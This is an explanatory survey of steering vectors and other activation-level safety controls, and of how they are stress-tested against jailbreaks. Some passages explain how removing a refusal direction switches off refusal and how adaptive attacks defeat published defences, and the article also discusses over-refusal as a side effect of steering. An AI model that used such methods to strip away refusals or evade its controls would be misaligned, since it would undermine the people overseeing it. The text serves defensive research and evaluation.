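# How well steering and other concept-level safety controls withstand adversarial prompts

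## What are concept-level and steering-based safety controls?

Concept-level safety controls make a language model safer by acting on its internal representation of a concept, such as harmfulness or refusal. Steering, the best known, adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal state while it runs to make a chosen behaviour more or less likely. Other techniques keep the internal state within a range, intervene only when that state looks dangerous, or alter the model so that it can no longer produce the concept. Much of the interest in these controls comes from jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse.

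The field took its current name from *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023). The paper started from patterns across whole layers, whereas earlier interpretability research had mostly tried to explain models neuron by neuron. It divided the work into reading (finding how a model represents a concept) and control (changing that representation to change what the model does). The literature grew quickly, and *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) drew on more than 130 papers.

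### Activations and concept directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer uses a token's current list and information from earlier tokens to compute a correction, which it adds to the list. This running total is called the residual stream, and the list for one token at one layer is called an activation. In the models that researchers usually study, an activation holds thousands of numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token.

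Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a change made to the stream at layer 15 persists in later layers unless one of them cancels it. This makes the residual stream a convenient place to intervene.

Just as a list of two numbers is a point on a plane, a list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Any arrow in that space is a direction, and the projection of an activation onto a direction measures how far along it the point lies. One activation therefore has a coordinate along thousands of directions at once (*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, 2025). A concept direction is one along which a concept varies. For example, harmful requests tend to have high coordinates along a harmfulness direction, and harmless requests tend to have low ones.

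Many concepts seem to line up this way, though nothing guarantees it. The classic evidence dates from 2013, when researchers found that the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" roughly matched the difference between those for "man" and "woman". *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation. A model's last step multiplies a vector f for the context by a vector g for each candidate token, and the results set the probabilities. The log of the ratio between the probabilities of "king" and "queen" is therefore f · (g_king − g_queen). If this log ratio is the same for every male-female pair of words in any given context that leaves gender open, then the difference vectors must agree, at least within the space those contexts span, and their shared direction represents gender. The paper also proves,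 for a simplified training problem, that gradient descent (the standard training method) pushes these difference vectors toward a common direction even when that condition fails.

The proofs cover only the final layer, as Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, but steering usually works best in the middle layers. Some concepts are also not represented as straight lines. Models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example. How accurately a linear classifier can read a concept also depends on how the concept is defined. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a model trained on the board game Othello, in which a linear classifier read the colour of each piece from the activations with only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours", accuracy reached 99%.

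Models also seem to represent more concepts than they have dimensions. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) describes the hypothesis that they do this by giving concepts directions that are almost perpendicular. If so, steering along one direction slightly shifts the others. A direction that detects a concept well may also have little effect when used for steering, as Zou and colleagues noted at the outset.

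### From two sets of prompts to a steering vector

The usual recipe for finding a direction is the difference in means. Run a set of harmful prompts through the model, record the activation at a chosen layer and token, and average the results to get μ₁. Do the same with harmless prompts to get μ₀. Then

v = μ₁ − μ₀.

To see why this works, write each activation as b + c·d + r. Here b is common to all prompts, d is the concept direction, c is 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones, and r is everything else about the prompt. Averaging and subtracting removes b and leaves

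v = d + (r̄₁ − r̄₀),

where r̄₁ and r̄₀ are the averages of r over the two sets. If the sets match in every respect except harm, the bracket shrinks towards zero and v is close to d. If the harmful prompts also happen to be longer or ruder, length or rudeness leaks into the vector. Careful pairing reduces the problem. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, for instance, build vectors for behavioural traits from pairs of multiple-choice prompts that are identical up to the final answer letter. The recipe is crude but hard to beat: in six of the seven papers that Wehner and colleagues found comparing ways to extract a direction, the difference in means did best.

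The steering rule is then

h ← h + αv,

where h is an activation and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the other way. The projection of h onto v is h · v / ‖v‖, where ‖v‖ is the length of v, and steering raises it by exactly α‖v‖. Some researchers first rescale v to length one, as in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), so that α itself is the size of the shift.

Take a model whose activations have only two numbers. Let the harmful prompts average (4, 3) and the harmless ones (1, −1). Then v = (3, 4), which has length 5. A new prompt arrives with activation (2, 0). Its projection is (2 × 3 + 0 × 4) / 5 = 1.2. With α = 0.5, steering adds (1.5, 2) to every activation:

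| | Activation before | Projection before | Activation after | Projection after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average harmless prompt | (1, −1) | −0.2 | (2.5, 1) | 2.3 |
| New prompt | (2, 0) | 1.2 | (3.5, 2) | 3.7 |
| Average harmful prompt | (4, 3) | 4.8 | (5.5, 5) | 7.3 |

Suppose the model refuses whenever the projection is above 2.3, halfway between the two original averages. If the new prompt is a disguised harmful request, steering makes the model refuse it, since its projection is now 3.7. But steering also raises the average harmless prompt to 2.3, so the model will refuse many ordinary requests. Refusing a harmless request because it looks harmful is called over-refusal, and it is a persistent drawback of steering every prompt.

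Zou and colleagues tried a sign-dependent rule, which adds the vector when the prompt's projection is positive and subtracts it when the projection is negative. In the example, at the same strength, the new prompt still moves up to 3.7, but the average harmless prompt moves down to −2.7, away from the line. They tested this rule and plain addition on Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, using a harmfulness direction extracted from 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions. The test set had 500 new instructions, half of them harmful. Without any control, the model refused 65% of the harmful instructions under a hand-written jailbreak and 16% under an automatically generated one. Plain addition raised these figures to 78% and 81%, and the sign-dependent rule raised them to 84% and 83%. On prompts without a jailbreak, however, the share of harmless instructions the model followed fell from 94% to 86%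 with plain addition and to 88% with the sign-dependent rule.

Neither of those two ready-made jailbreaks was designed to defeat the control. In later work, defences that rely on internal representations have done much worse against adaptive attacks, which target the particular defence under test. Derya and Sunar (2026) conclude in *Revisiting JBShield* that success against fixed attacks does not imply robustness against adaptive ones.

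### The refusal direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024), published a year later, did the most to focus this work on refusal. Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between its mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at several token positions. Each difference was a candidate vector, and they kept the one that best controlled refusal on separate validation prompts.

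Arditi and colleagues tested whether refusal depends on this direction with two interventions, using 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests. Adding the vector made models refuse harmless requests. Removing it, by subtracting from each activation its component along the direction, made them stop refusing most harmful ones. The two results matter more together than either does alone. Adding a large enough vector of almost any kind will disrupt a model somehow, but it is much harder to explain why deleting one direction out of thousands would switch off refusal unless refusal depends on it.

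A developer can use this finding to strengthen refusal with one vector, but anyone who can edit the model can weaken refusal just as easily. They can also apply the same arithmetic to the weights, so that no layer adds anything along the vector's direction.

The direction's meaning is less clear than its effect. Arditi and colleagues leave open whether it tracks harm in the request, the model's coming refusal, or some blend of the two. The answer depends partly on how the prompts are sorted. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* sorts its prompts by whether the model refused them, whereas Arditi and colleagues sort by whether the request is harmful. The two groupings differ only where safety fails, on harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. Refusal may also have more than one direction, since *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports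 distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal.

### Six kinds of control

Researchers have built quite different controls on these foundations. The table sorts them by what they do. The last column, which lists the assumption behind each control, matters most for jailbreaks because an attacker can search for prompts on which that assumption fails.

| Control | What it does | What it assumes about unseen prompts |
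|---|---|---|
| Always-on steering | It adds the same steering vector to the activations for every prompt. | The vector has the same effect on new prompts as on the ones that produced it, and harmless prompts tolerate the push. |
| Activation capping | It leaves activations alone until their component along one direction passes a set limit, then moves that component back to the limit. | Normal behaviour on new prompts stays within the range measured on sample responses, and harmful behaviour leaves it. |
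| Gated steering | It runs a test on the activations (the gate) and steers only if the prompt tests as harmful. | New harmful prompts still trip the gate, and harmless ones do not. |
| Feature clamping | It uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features, and holds one chosen feature at a fixed value. | The feature stands for the same concept in new text and covers all of it. |
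| Circuit breaker | It fine-tunes the model to redirect the representations behind harmful output, so that the output breaks down. | New harmful requests produce representations close to those in the fine-tuning data. |
| Concept erasure | It changes the model so that it can no longer produce a chosen concept. | No new prompt reaches the concept by a route that the erasure missed. |

Capping illustrates these assumptions. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a direction that separates a model's default assistant persona from the other characters it can play. They set the limit along that direction from the projections of sampled responses, so it reflects only that sample. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that limits calibrated on English did not transfer to other languages.

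A gate, which decides when or how strongly to steer the model, adds a second point of failure because a prompt that evades detection does not trigger the steering. The gate may compare the activation with a concept direction or use a small classifier, and some versions vary the steering strength instead of switching it on and off. Either way, the control works only if the concept can be both detected and steered.

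Feature clamping converts activations into SAE features and back, which loses some information. Wehner and colleagues note that this conversion reduces capability more and takes more compute than adding a vector does. The trained SAE may also lack a feature for the concept a developer cares about.

The rows overlap. Zou and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned small add-on weights until the model's activations resembled steered ones, which builds always-on steering into the model. Erasure can also be either a projection at run time or a change to the weights.

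### How they differ from refusal training and text filters

Most chat models learn to refuse unsafe requests through training on examples or human feedback that reward refusal. This training shapes the model's outputs but doesn't specify the internal process that produces them. Li and colleagues describe the result as brittle because training suppresses the unsafe capabilities without removing them. A steering vector acts on an identified internal quantity, but it also leaves the capabilities in place. Only circuit breakers and concept erasure try to make them inaccessible.

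Text filters sit outside the model. Some are simple rules, and others are guard models, which are separate classifiers that judge whether a prompt or answer is harmful. They work on surface text, and Derya and Sunar point out that guard models therefore miss strings of characters that look meaningless but still change what the model does. The model's internal state can be more informative. In the Vicuna experiment, the harmfulness direction still separated harmful from harmless instructions with more than 90% accuracy under both jailbreaks, including the one that bypassed the model's refusals most of the time. The model therefore complied with requests that it represented internally as harmful, which is probably the best reason to think that an internal control could succeed where training and filters fail.

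Steering also has practical advantages. Applying a steering vector requires no retraining and adds negligible computation, and Zou and colleagues typically needed between 5 and 128 examples to extract a direction. Operators can adjust the strength or set it separately for each request. A developer who steers along a harmfulness direction also has at least a hypothesis about what the intervention changes, which fine-tuning on thousands of examples does not provide.

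The six controls do not all share these advantages. Circuit breakers and many forms of erasure change the weights, and their strength is not adjustable. Controls that act at run time protect only the copies of the model on which the operator applies them, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without them. The target may also be less readable than it seems, because a vector that produces the right behaviour is not necessarily the model's own representation of the concept. Wehner and colleagues cite one experiment that found 800 mutually perpendicular vectors, each of which steered a model towards writing code.

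In the comparisons that Wehner and colleagues collected, these methods controlled the target behaviour better than prompting in 75% of cases and better than fine-tuning in 72%. Most of those comparisons come from papers proposing a new method of this kind, which biases them in its favour. On one of the more thorough independent benchmarks, prompting was better at steering concrete topics. Only 35% of the surveyed papers report how the intervention affected the model's general abilities. Most also measured success on prompts similar to the ones that produced the vector, which are the easiest for any of these controls to handle and the ones an attacker has least reason to use.

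## How is such a control stress-tested?

A harder test starts from a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) divides a threat model for jailbreaks into three parts: a rule for what counts as success, the harmful requests of interest, and the conditions of the attack, such as access and resources. The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. If two tests differ in any of the three parts, their ASRs may not be comparable.

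The attacker's access matters a great deal for controls that work on activations. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can read its activations. A black-box attacker can only send prompts and see the output, which is often just text but may include next-token probabilities.

### From plain requests to adaptive attacks

These tests run roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Test | What the attacker needs | What passing shows |
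|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | A list of requests | The model refuses undisguised requests, which it might do without the control. |
| Reworded or translated requests | The same list in other words, formats or languages | The control responds to meaning as well as to familiar wording, at least for these variants. |
| Fixed jailbreak templates | Published jailbreaks, often written for other models | The control resists those particular jailbreaks. |
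| Automated rewriting | A program that revises prompts, guided by the model's replies (black-box) or its internals (white-box) | The control resists that program for a given number of attempts. |
| Multi-turn conversations | The model's replies over a whole conversation | The control still works when no single message gives the request away. |
| Adaptive attacks | Knowledge of the control, plus black-box or white-box access to the protected model | People who set out to break this control failed, with that access and effort. |

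Plain requests have become a weak test of a safety control. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), who reviewed 116 jailbreak attacks and 63 defences, point out that current models often resist such requests better than earlier models did, even without an added control. They therefore recommend measuring how much a defence improves on the undefended model. For example, a defence with a 2% attack success rate (ASR) has achieved little if the undefended model's rate was 3%.

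Researchers often take harmful requests and scoring methods from one of three public benchmarks. For the broadest, *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) collected 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text-only, and ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. They found no model that held up well against every attack, and no attack that worked well on every model, so a good result against one kind of attack is weak evidence of resistance to others. *JailbreakBench* (2024) archives attack prompts so that other researchers can rerun them, and applies the same measures to every kind of attack. *StrongREJECT*, by Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), has 313 prompts and a scoring method that gives little credit for useless answers.

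Publishing the test prompts makes results reproducible but also lets developers train against them, as *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) notes. HarmBench reserves 410 of its behaviours for testing and forbids tuning on them, but it relies on researchers to follow this rule.

### What to measure besides ASR

A control that makes a model refuse every request or answer only in gibberish has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero. A useful test therefore measures ASR, over-refusal, general ability and coherence on the same model at the same steering strength.

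*Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) covers most of this list. It reports StrongREJECT scores under six families of attack, over-refusal on questions near the border between safe and harmful, and accuracy on three standard tests of ability. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) handles coherence well because it counts degenerate output separately from refusals and harmful answers, so a broken answer does not count as a refusal. Its check on harmless prompts is weaker because its 50 everyday questions, such as how a refrigerator works, do not look harmful. None of them triggered a refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) uses a more suitable set of 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, a benchmark built to provoke over-refusal.

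Stress tests need more than one measure, because a control can change safety behaviour while barely affecting general ability. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) examined steering applied during fine-tuning to prevent unwanted traits. General ability and coherence barely changed, yet steering against hallucination lowered the HarmBench attack success rate by 39–85 percentage points on all three models tested.

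A control can also lower its ASR through over-refusal if some of the test prompts labeled harmful are reasonable requests. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found that many did not ask for anything that a provider's policy forbids. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two acceptable.

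Stress tests need additional measurements when the model uses tools. *TACT-Bench* (2026) tests such models in multi-turn conversations. It separates failures caused by the attack from refusals and records whether the model completes harmless tasks without breaking rules. Tests should also cover the model's plans, memory and tool calls, which Mia and colleagues found can remain unsafe even when a defence filters the final response.

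### Who decides whether an attack succeeded

A large test produces thousands of answers, so researchers usually use an automated judge to score them. Early judges searched for stock phrases of refusal and counted every other answer as a success, even if it was useless. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce one paper's 43% attack success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into a less common language, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

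Their own judge is a language model that follows a rubric. It decides whether the answer is a refusal, rates how specific and convincing it is on scales rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and computes

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

A refusal scores 0. An answer that complies but rates only 0.25 for specificity and 0.5 for being convincing scores 0.375, whereas a phrase-matching judge would count it as a full success.

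"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" validated its judge against 1,361 answers, using the median of five people's ratings for each. On a 0–1 scale, phrase matching overstated harm by an average of 0.48, while the HarmBench and StrongREJECT judges were each off by about 0.01. A further experiment with 37 jailbreaks helps explain the gap, because the jailbreaks that made models most willing to answer also tended to make the answers worse.

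But HarmBench and StrongREJECT define success differently. The HarmBench judge counts any clear attempt at the harmful task, even code that would not run, because Mazeika and colleagues wanted to separate a model's safety from its competence. That suits a refusal vector, which is supposed to change whether the model attempts harmful tasks. StrongREJECT emphasizes useful detail, so it is a better fit for concept erasure, which is meant to change the model's capabilities.

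More recent checks disagree about how far to trust these judges. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six of them on 400 human-labelled answers from four models. The best agreed with people 92% of the time, StrongREJECT's rubric 90% and the HarmBench classifier 88%. A second set contained 330 answers, none of them refusals, of which people had marked 73 as successful jailbreaks. JailbreakBench's judging prompt reached 85.5% accuracy there, but a judge that always said "failed" would have reached 78%. More than a third of the successes it reported were false. (Mu ran the prompt on a substitute model, so the original judge may do better.)

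*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is much more pessimistic about judges. It used 6,642 human labels on answers from four open models, and the four judges it tested often had close to chance accuracy on a balanced subset. One judge had already flagged every answer as harmful, and people agreed in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. This selection explains part of the conflict with Mu's results, since it removes the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The near-chance accuracy therefore applies to doubtful cases rather than all answers. But doubtful cases matter most when a control works well, because they can then make up most of the few attacks recorded as successful. The paper also notes that the garbled output of circuit breakers may be even harder to judge.

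Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the damage. Let α be the true ASR, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. On average,

reported ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Two models with the same true ASR of 50% can get different reported ASRs from the same judge. If the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first model's answers, the reported ASR is 46%. If it has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the second's, the reported ASR is 60%. The second model looks far less safe, although the judge is 80% accurate on both. By the same formula, if a control stops every attack, the reported ASR equals the judge's FPR, which was 4–6% even for the best judge in Mu's comparison.

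People can check for the judge's mistakes by reading a sample of answers from each model and each attack, including some that the judge marked as safe. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) read 20 answers that the judge had marked as successful attacks and 20 that it had marked as safe. They found one mistake in the first group and three in the second. Samples this small reveal only high error rates, since one mistake in 20 is compatible with a true error rate of about 20%.

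### Small samples and repeated attempts

Suppose that a control faces 100 harmful prompts and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^100. It falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03.

If none of 100 attack attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so it is about 1% for StrongREJECT's 313 prompts. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a success. The bound assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of the prompts the control will receive. Attackers choose prompts because they work, so blocking every old jailbreak in a test doesn't put an upper bound on how often a new one will succeed.

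Attackers can also try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 5% and k = 20, this is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64.

A control that stops 95% of attempts would fail at least once 64% of the time against someone who tries 20 times, assuming that every request has the same 5% chance of success on each attempt. If instead 5% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, the attack success rate after 20 attempts is still 5%. Real models fall somewhere between these extremes, so a single-attempt test cannot show how well a control withstands repeated attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a modest number of attempts to estimate how the chance of success varies across requests, then extrapolates to larger numbers.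 It found that one attack can succeed less often than another on a single attempt but more often over many.

Some published comparisons allow one attack more attempts than another. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a paper that reported an attack success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival, but the first figure allowed 392 answers per request and the second only one. An attack with a 1% chance per answer would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as broken only if every attempt succeeds. If each attempt has a 90% chance of success, at least one of 20 is almost certain to succeed, but all 20 succeed only 12% of the time. This stricter rule measures how reliable an attack is, but the looser one is usually more relevant to a safety control because an attacker may need only one answer.

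Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers has an 87% chance of flagging at least one in 100. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest reported attack success rate relied on very many attempts, and it had the lowest rate after a correction for false successes.

Percentage changes can mislead in both directions. A control that cuts ASR from 4% to 1% achieves a 75% reduction but stops only three more attacks per hundred. Another that cuts it from 90% to 45% achieves a smaller relative reduction but stops 45 more per hundred, though an attacker with five independent attempts still has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Readers need the ASR with and without the control, as well as the number of prompts tested. In a test with 100 prompts, ASR halves from 2% to 1% if just one fewer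 prompt succeeds.

### Why adaptive testing became the standard

The demand for adaptive attacks comes from image recognition, where tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it. Researchers proposed many defences in the 2010s, and others kept breaking them. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), one team evaded ten detection methods in 2017, and another broke seven of nine defences from a leading 2018 conference. The second team's paper, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), says that an adaptive attack is designed after the defence is completely specified.

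According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), the share of new defences that their developers had tested adaptively rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all 13 recent defences they examined. Many developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without rethinking it for their own. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can fully automate adaptive testing, because each defence needs its own analysis.

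Research on language models then repeated the early mistakes. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Attacker Moves Second* that most developers tested their defences on fixed sets of old jailbreaks or with generic automated attacks. They ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. On a selected subset of scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while participants in a competition with more than 500 entrants collectively succeeded every time. The human figure counts a success by any participant, so it overstates what a single person could do.

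The 12 defences included a circuit breaker, which also failed, but no steering vector, cap or SAE control. Most of the others relied on special prompts, training or filters. The study is therefore stronger evidence against trusting fixed tests than against steering.

Fixed tests can even rank defences in the wrong order. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compared two ways of training a model to ignore prompt injections, one applied to its outputs and the other to its activations. On the open model GPT-OSS-20B, fixed attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time against output training and 29.6% against activation training. Adaptive attacks reversed the order, succeeding 57.4% of the time against output training and 37.0% against activation training. The fixed and adaptive figures come from different benchmarks,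 which may account for some of the reversal.

### When a white-box attack is the wrong test

A white-box attack assumes that the attacker can read a model's activations and calculate how a change of wording would shift them, which people who use the model through a website cannot do. Schwinn and Geisler consider attacks that directly alter the numerical form of a prompt unrealistically strong for proprietary models and relevant mainly to open ones. A control could fail a white-box test and still stop nearly everyone who uses the hosted model. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) raised the same possibility for image defences that white-box attacks had already broken. But anyone who holds the weights of an open model can remove such a control.

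This argument justifies limiting the attacker's access, but not assuming that the attacker is ignorant or gives up easily. Nasr and colleagues assume, as is usual in computer security, that attackers know the design and have ample computing power. For one of the 12 defences they tested, secrecy helped only a little. An attack that took no account of how the defence worked succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 95% when the attacker had full knowledge of it.

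For a hosted model, the most informative test is adaptive and black-box. *Steerable by Design* (2026) ran such a test on steering. The attackers saw only the steered model's replies and searched for text that would cancel the steered concept. Under attack, two ordinary models steered by written instructions kept 26% and 19% of their original concept scores. A model trained from the start to be steerable kept 92% and 88% under its two steering methods. The attackers were not seeking harmful answers, so these figures do not measure resistance to jailbreaks, but the same method could be used to test a refusal vector.

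## Does a steering vector work on prompts unlike those it was built from?

Developers build a steering vector from a few dozen or a few hundred prompts, but even users who aren't attacking the model send prompts unlike these. They write in other languages, set up role-plays and add their own instructions. Researchers call a prompt out-of-distribution if it differs in this way from those used to build or tune a control. Most tests of steering on such prompts use multiple-choice questions about a model's attitudes, so they measure how well steering generalizes, but not how often a steered model refuses harmful requests.

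### Inputs steered the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They tested Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat on 40 datasets, most of them about a trait such as a desire for power or a political view. Each question had two possible answers, one of which expressed the trait. For each dataset, they built a difference-in-means vector from 40% of the questions, used 10% to choose settings, and tested the vector on the remaining 50%.

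Their measure was the log of the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers:

m = log(P(trait answer) / P(other answer)).

They recorded m at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line to the results, and called the line's slope "steerability". With a slope of 1, raising the strength by 1 multiplies the odds of the trait answer by about 2.7. If the slope is negative, the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

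Steering was unreliable even on prompts like those the vector was built from. The slope varied widely between questions in every dataset, and in several datasets it was negative for almost half of the questions. The average effect can be positive despite this. For example, if a vector raises m by 2 on half of the questions and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the average effect is +0.5.

Part of the variation came from how the answers were labelled rather than from the trait. Some vectors worked better when the trait answer was labelled A, others when it was labelled B, and the more effective letter differed between datasets. Tan and colleagues had randomized the labels when they built the vectors, but this did not solve the problem.

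To test unfamiliar prompts, they added a sentence that encouraged or discouraged the trait. In the simplest test, they built the vector from ordinary prompts and then added the sentence to the user's message. In a harder test, they built the vector with a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) that encouraged the trait and tested it with a user's message that discouraged it, or the reverse. Datasets that were easy to steer on ordinary prompts mostly remained so, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. But a rank correlation compares only the order of the datasets, so it would still be 1 if the added sentence halved the slope for every dataset. The average slope did fall, particularly on Qwen.

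The vectors also transferred somewhat better between settings in which the unsteered model already behaved similarly. The correlation between the gap in behaviour and the share of steerability retained was weak (−0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen), but it is a concern for safety because developers most need a vector to work on prompts where the model starts to behave differently.

In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) varied the prompts used to build the vector and kept the test format fixed. Their seven prompt types differed in whether they included the answer, an instruction for or against the trait, or five worked examples. They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets, using 250 questions to build each vector and 500 to test it.

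Vectors built from all seven prompt formats worked on average, and no format was clearly best. But steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst. These figures count any shift in the wrong direction, however small, so far fewer answers may have changed. Vectors from different formats often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular). Reliability depended on the behaviour the vector was meant to control and very little on the prompt format, even though changing the format changed the vector a great deal.

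### Predicting which vectors will be reliable

Braun and colleagues found two warning signs that a developer can check before steering. The first is that the training differences point in widely different directions. Each difference comes from a pair of prompts, one with the behaviour and one without, and the difference-in-means vector v is the average of these differences. If their directions vary widely, v may not resemble any of them.

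Take two behaviours with four training pairs each, in a model whose activations have only two numbers. Every difference has length 5. The "push" columns show how far steering moves an activation along that pair's own difference, after rescaling both vectors to a length of 4.5:

| Pair | Aligned difference | Cosine with v | Push | Scattered difference | Cosine with v | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
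| 1 | (4, 3) | 0.8 | 3.6 | (4, 3) | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| 2 | (4, −3) | 0.8 | 3.6 | (4, −3) | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| 3 | (5, 0) | 1.0 | 4.5 | (−3, 4) | −0.6 | −2.7 |
| 4 | (5, 0) | 1.0 | 4.5 | (−3, −4) | −0.6 | −2.7 |
| Average | v = (4.5, 0) | 0.9 | 4.05 | v = (0.5, 0) | 0.1 | 0.45 |

Suppose each pair's difference points the way the activation must move for the model to express the behaviour on that prompt. Steering then helps on all four aligned pairs, but it pushes two of the four scattered pairs the wrong way, even though the average push is positive. Doubling the steering strength does not fix this, because it also doubles the push in the wrong direction. A v much shorter than the individual differences suggests that they disagree in direction. When all the differences have length L, the length of v is L times their average cosine with v, or 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 for the aligned set and 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 for the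 scattered one.

The second warning sign is poor separation. Project all the training activations onto v, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average projections with and without the behaviour. If s is the typical spread within each group, then

d′ = (m₁ − m₀) / s.

If the two groups' averages are 4 apart and the spread is 1, d′ is 4, and a cut-off halfway between the averages misclassifies about 2% of activations, assuming the groups are bell-shaped. If the spread is 4, d′ is 1 and the error rate is 31%. An activation's position along v is then a weak predictor of whether the model will show the behaviour, so there is less reason to expect that moving the activation along v will produce the behaviour.

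More data would not fix a poor vector. Braun and colleagues built vectors from repeated samples of 200–500 questions, and the results were almost identical, with cosine similarities above 0.99. The method produced a stable direction, but for some behaviours that direction was not useful. Braun (2025) extends this work in a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, and argues that a single straight direction is too simple to describe these behaviours. The thesis uses the same model and datasets, so it is not an independent confirmation.

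In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) tested six newer models from three families on 38 datasets, seven of them about safety. They measured separation with a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of v divided by the total variance within the two groups. This ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76 overall and at 0.69–0.82 on individual models. Agreement among the differences correlated with steerability nearly as strongly.

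Experiments on artificial activations with a known true direction suggest a possible reason. The signal-to-noise ratio closely tracked how well v matched that direction (a rank correlation of 0.91) and depended much less on how many other features were active, so a high ratio seems to indicate that the recipe has found the right direction. However, the evidence from real models is only correlational, and a correlation of 0.76 explains about 58% of the variation. The test questions also came from the same datasets as the training questions, so a high ratio does not guarantee that a vector will work on unfamiliar prompts. A low ratio is still a good reason to reject a vector.

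### Other languages, role prompts and rewording

In the broadest recent comparison, *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 models. To test unfamiliar prompts, they built each control in English and applied it to prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. An automated judge scored each answer from 0 to 2 for the target concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The table gives changes from the unsteered 2-billion-parameter model, averaged over 50 concepts. The last column is the share of the improvement in a combined score that remained after the change of language.

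| Method | Gain in concept (English → other languages) | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 | 100% |
| Trained vectors with varying strength | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.07 → 0.05 | 92% |
| Difference in means | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.26 → 0.58 | 46% |

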